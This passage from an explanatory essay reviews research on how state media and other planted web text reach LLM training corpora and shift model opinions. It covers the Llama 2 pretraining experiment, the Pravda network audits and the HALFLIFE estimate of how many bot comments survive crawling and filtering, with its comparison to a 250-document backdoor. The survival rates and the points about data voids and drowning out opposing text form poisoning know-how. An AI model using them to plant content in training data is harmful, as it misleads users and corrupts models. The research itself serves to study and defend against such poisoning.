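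A persistent author may have a better chance of creating a conditional persona. Her name, favourite terms or distinctive style could serve as a cue. Other people's essays on the same subject could help the model associate her opinions with that cue, as the current bird names did for Michael. A user who wrote in her vocabulary might then get her views on parking, while everyone else would still get the model's default opinion. This is speculation, because *Homeopathic Learning* did not test pretraining.

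Web text could also influence personas indirectly, by supplying the characters that fine-tuning later selects. The bird-name models expressed nineteenth-century views about immigration and medicine that they weren't fine-tuned on, apparently because they had learned from earlier text that such views go with old-fashioned names. Similarly, if many writers associated support for parking reform with the helpful, careful manner that developers train into assistants, fine-tuning for that manner might also produce the opinion. One essayist would have to change an association that a model had learned from many other people's documents, and none of these experiments shows that a few hundred essays could do that.

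## State media and other persuasive text on the open web

One essayist can hardly outweigh thousands of documents by other people, but a government can publish hundreds of thousands of its own. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ask whether such publishing has already changed what chatbots write about politics. They report six studies, mostly on China, only one of which changes a model's training data.

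### Chinese state text in a training corpus

The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl.

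Two documents counted as a match if their overlap in five-word sequences passed a cut-off of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical text). Two research assistants read samples of pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86 and 95 per cent of them involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text, matched state text. The rate was similar for documents that mentioned football or the weather, but for those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions it ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the leader or institution.

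These are shares of documents, not words. Most of the matching pages reproduced only some passages, and many combined several unrelated items. But the two collections cover only part of what the state publishes, and match rates were higher when the researchers used 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, together with transcripts of the main television news.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest reached the corpus through other websites, so blocking the official sites would have removed a small part of this text.

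Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested for memorised text. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably trained on the text, but this does not show that they favour its source.

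### The experiment with added pretraining

To test for an effect on opinions, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They chose it partly because its training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news articles, a second on unscripted articles with similar topics and dates from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on general Chinese web pages. Each version received up to 64,000 documents. The researchers saved a copy after every 6,400 documents and fine-tuned all the copies on the same English instructions.

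Each copy then answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received the instructions but no extra Chinese text, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. The copy given 6,400 scripted articles won almost 80 per cent of its comparisons, when it would have won about half if the added text had made no difference.

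The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country.

All three versions trained on the same number of Chinese documents, so extra Chinese text cannot explain why the scripted articles had the largest effect. This is good evidence that ordinary political prose, with no trigger, can change a model's answers. The size of the change is harder to judge, because an answer can win a comparison with either a slightly warmer tone or a reversed opinion. The test of product preferences planted in pretraining had the same weakness.

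The experiment gives little evidence that 250 documents would be enough. The smallest number tested was 6,400 articles, more than 25 times as many. The scripted articles were the only text in the added stage of pretraining, so nothing diluted or contradicted them as their number rose, and the result cannot separate the effect of their number from that of their share of the text. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, 6,400 articles would be 0.003 per cent of the documents. That corpus actually contains about 480 times as many matching documents, mixed with some 186 million others.

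Waight and colleagues also point out that the model saw the state text after everything else in pretraining, which probably increased the text's influence. They present the experiment as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

### Answers in different languages

The scripted articles affected answers in Chinese most. They also affected answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and, to a lesser extent, answers in other languages, including English. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should also be more favourable to the Chinese government when people question them in Chinese.

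The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that readers could not tell which was which. Nine research assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. When AI models were the judges, the figure ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. For questions about other countries, the research assistants' figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. Questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT and Chinese question-and-answer sites produced the same pattern.

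The comparison with other countries shows that the models are not simply more positive about everything in Chinese, but it doesn't establish that state media caused the difference. People writing in Chinese without state direction may still write more favorably about China than people writing in English, and a developer's post-training may work differently in the two languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all of them together.

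Their last study is correlational and covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country's politics in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models were not simply more favourable to all governments in those languages. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens write online, and the researchers did not alter a training corpus to test which difference matters.

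Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes a later audit of a newer model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries. The local-language answers again favoured those in power more where the media were less open.

A correlation also appears in corpora that are mostly English. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used another language model to label their positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, they calculated

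stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents in support of a policy and O the number opposed. Three supporting documents for every opposing one give a stance of 0.5, whether there are four documents in total or four million. The stances in the data correlated strongly with those the models expressed (r = 0.88).

We would expect this result if share within a subject determined the outcome, since the formula ignores both the absolute count and all text on other subjects. But the three corpora took very similar positions, so comparing them reveals little about whether a model changes when its data does. Another factor, such as opinions common among both web authors and the people who write post-training examples, could produce the same correlation.

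### State media as a share of each language

State media from many countries, including China, appear in these corpora. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large open training corpora for pages from state media websites and found 118 million, in 114 languages. The table gives the share of pages in five languages. The last column is the product of the first two, so it is approximate.

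| Language | Pages in the corpus | Share from state media | State media pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 30,000 |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 20,000 |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 160,000 |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 7 million |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 1.3 million |

There are over 40 times as many state media pages in Chinese as in Uyghur, but the Chinese pages make up a far smaller share of Chinese text than the Uyghur pages do of Uyghur text. The 30,000 Uyghur pages are less than 0.001% of the whole multilingual corpus. This matters little for questions asked in Uyghur, because a language model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question and, according to the counting model, unrelated text does not compete with the planted answer.

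State media's share of text also varies by subject within a language. Chinese state outlets could publish a negligible share of all Chinese text and still supply much of the Chinese text about a party congress, as the CulturaX figures suggest.

The 17.8 per cent covers the outlets of every government, including public broadcasters with editorial independence, so it does not measure Chinese propaganda alone. State media account for 7.7 per cent of pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and all of those pages come from independent outlets. For Uyghur, 58.5 per cent of the state media pages come from outlets that the researchers class as state-controlled, and the rest have no label. The state-controlled class has included the US government's foreign broadcasters since a reclassification in 2025.

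The count also misses state text that other websites have copied. In CulturaX, only 12 per cent of the matching documents were on known government or news sites. Counting only those would have reduced the Chinese share from 1.64 to about 0.2 per cent. That happens to equal the figure in the table, although the two projects used different corpora and lists of outlets.

State media's share of English-language pages fell from 0.36 per cent in 2013 to 0.19 per cent in 2025, but the proportion of those state media pages that came from state-controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 per cent. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the most recent jump to independent outlets starting to block web crawlers while most controlled outlets still allowed them. A government's share of the text on a subject can therefore grow without the government publishing more, because other publishers' articles disappear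 from the corpus.

The researchers compared 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, and extracted individual factual statements from both. In most of the ten topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 per cent of the statements. The Russian articles described Crimea as having rejoined Russia, while the Ukrainian articles described it as annexed. The imbalance was much smaller in the two countries' own languages. These percentages exclude all other sources, however. English has abundant reporting on Crimea from elsewhere, so the Russian outlets' share would be below 95 per cent in training data that included all of it.

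### The Pravda network and subjects with little coverage

The sharpest dispute about this kind of influence is over the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin websites whose pages DFRLab counted in Common Crawl. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard took this as evidence that the network had succeeded in "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with text.

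Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed. The references tended to appear in answers on subjects where reliable outlets had published little. The researchers call these gaps data voids, and argue that chatbots fall back on the network because they find no better sources.

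The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference between 5 per cent and a third. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the false claim was true or asked for help spreading it, which makes a chatbot more likely to repeat it. The second audit was small, so its lower figure is not a reliable estimate for chatbots in general either.

The two explanations are also more compatible than they sound. A propagandist can find a subject that nobody else has covered, or invent an event that nobody else could have covered, and then publish a great deal about it. A data void explains why this method works there and fails on well-reported subjects. If only 20 other pages discuss a village or a minor official, 250 planted pages make up over 90 per cent of the pages about it. The effect depends on that share, so it gives no reason to think that the same 250 pages would change a model's answers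 about the war as a whole.

Neither audit shows what the models had learned in training. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited specific Pravda articles as sources, which suggests they used live search. A chatbot with search can also find a journalist's correction the day it is published, which may hide an error the model learned in training.

Li, Haider and colleagues tested the effect of search without any training. They gave four models state media articles to read, then asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. A model's answers differed most between languages when it read only the English-language outlets of the country whose language the question was in. When it read articles from all the claimants together, its answers became more consistent but agreed less often with Wikipedia.

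Search can therefore pass on a government's position without any training. To have an effect through training, the text must first reach the corpus.

### From a comment section to a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimate how much text survives that journey. They consider someone who uses bots to post comments under other people's articles and blog posts, and calculate the chance that a comment ends up in a training corpus. Their analysis, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

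P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment systems on 3.4 per cent. They also replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted text, then ran the software that developers use to turn web pages into plain text. The software kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

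The third step removed far more. The researchers used the filters from Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open OLMo 3 models. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. Of those, 40.4 per cent passed a filter for English, and 47.1 per cent of the remainder passed a quality filter, which leaves 5.5 per cent. The whole calculation is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

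or 0.13 per cent. The quality filter did not check whether a comment was true. One that passed it claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

At this rate, a poisoner would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. Someone who picked only pages with comment sections would need to try about 6,300 pages, since roughly 4 per cent of comments on such pages survive the other two steps.

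Both numbers assume favourable conditions for the poisoner. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, for ethical reasons, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. In a larger sample of pages with comment systems, only about 23 per cent accepted comments from people without an account. Their estimate also assumes the crawler will revisit the page after the comment appears.

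The researchers compare their figure with the 250 documents used to plant a gibberish backdoor, but those documents were much longer. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the backdoor experiment. Matching that amount of text would take about 8,400 comments, and placing them would take over six million random pages.

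An essayist with her own website avoids the first step, but her pages still go through the filters. If her essays all passed the English filter and passed the other two at the same rate as the pages with comments, 34 out of 250 would remain. Carefully edited essays may do better than a typical blog page with comments. Still, the number of essays she has published is probably higher than the number a model will be trained on.

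Even text that survives may have no lasting effect. In the product experiment by Graf and colleagues, claims without chat labels raised the largest model's preference for the favoured product by 18.2 percentage points after pretraining. After fine-tuning, its preference was 0.3 points below that of a model trained without the claims. The planted text was 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or about 52 million tokens. A search of the training data would have found all of it, even though it had no effect that a user of the finished model would have noticed.

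The 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX and the 30,000 state media pages in Uyghur likewise show only that a model could have learned from the text. Finding out whether it did, and whether what it learned lasted through post-training, requires an experiment that changes the training text and tests the finished model. The Llama 2 experiment did this for a concentrated dose, but no one has done it for state media scattered through a full-sized corpus.

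### A government and an essayist

The scripted newspaper articles alone amount to about 130 a day for 11 years. An author writing one essay a week would need about 10,000 years to write as many.

Other websites then copy the government's text. The two Chinese collections contained about 620,000 articles after duplicates were removed, so there were roughly five matching web documents for each article. Other sites might copy a popular essayist's work at the same rate, which would turn her 250 pieces into 1,250 documents.

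A government can also keep its message consistent by having different newspapers print the same script. Waight and colleagues suggest that this consistent phrasing makes the message easier for a model to learn. An essayist can be just as consistent, but the state's text also reaches the corpus as news reports, official notices and private web pages, which gives it the kind of variety that helped models apply implanted facts.

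Censorship may be the larger advantage, because it removes contrary text. In the earlier parking example, there were 3,000 opposing documents, so the essayist's 250 pieces made up 7.7 per cent of the debate. A government that published the same 250 documents and deleted nine tenths of the opposing ones would have 45 per cent. A private author cannot delete opposing text, although she gains a little whenever publishers who disagree with her block crawlers.

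Organisations other than governments can have some of these advantages. In a small supplementary study of 41 national vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also influence models, and that this influence again depends on how concentrated a language's speakers are in one country. They expect influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a large amount, with consistent phrasing, in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. An essayist who writes about parking in English meets only the condition of consistent phrasing, but one who writes in a small language about a town nobody else covers might meet all three conditions with a few hundred pages.
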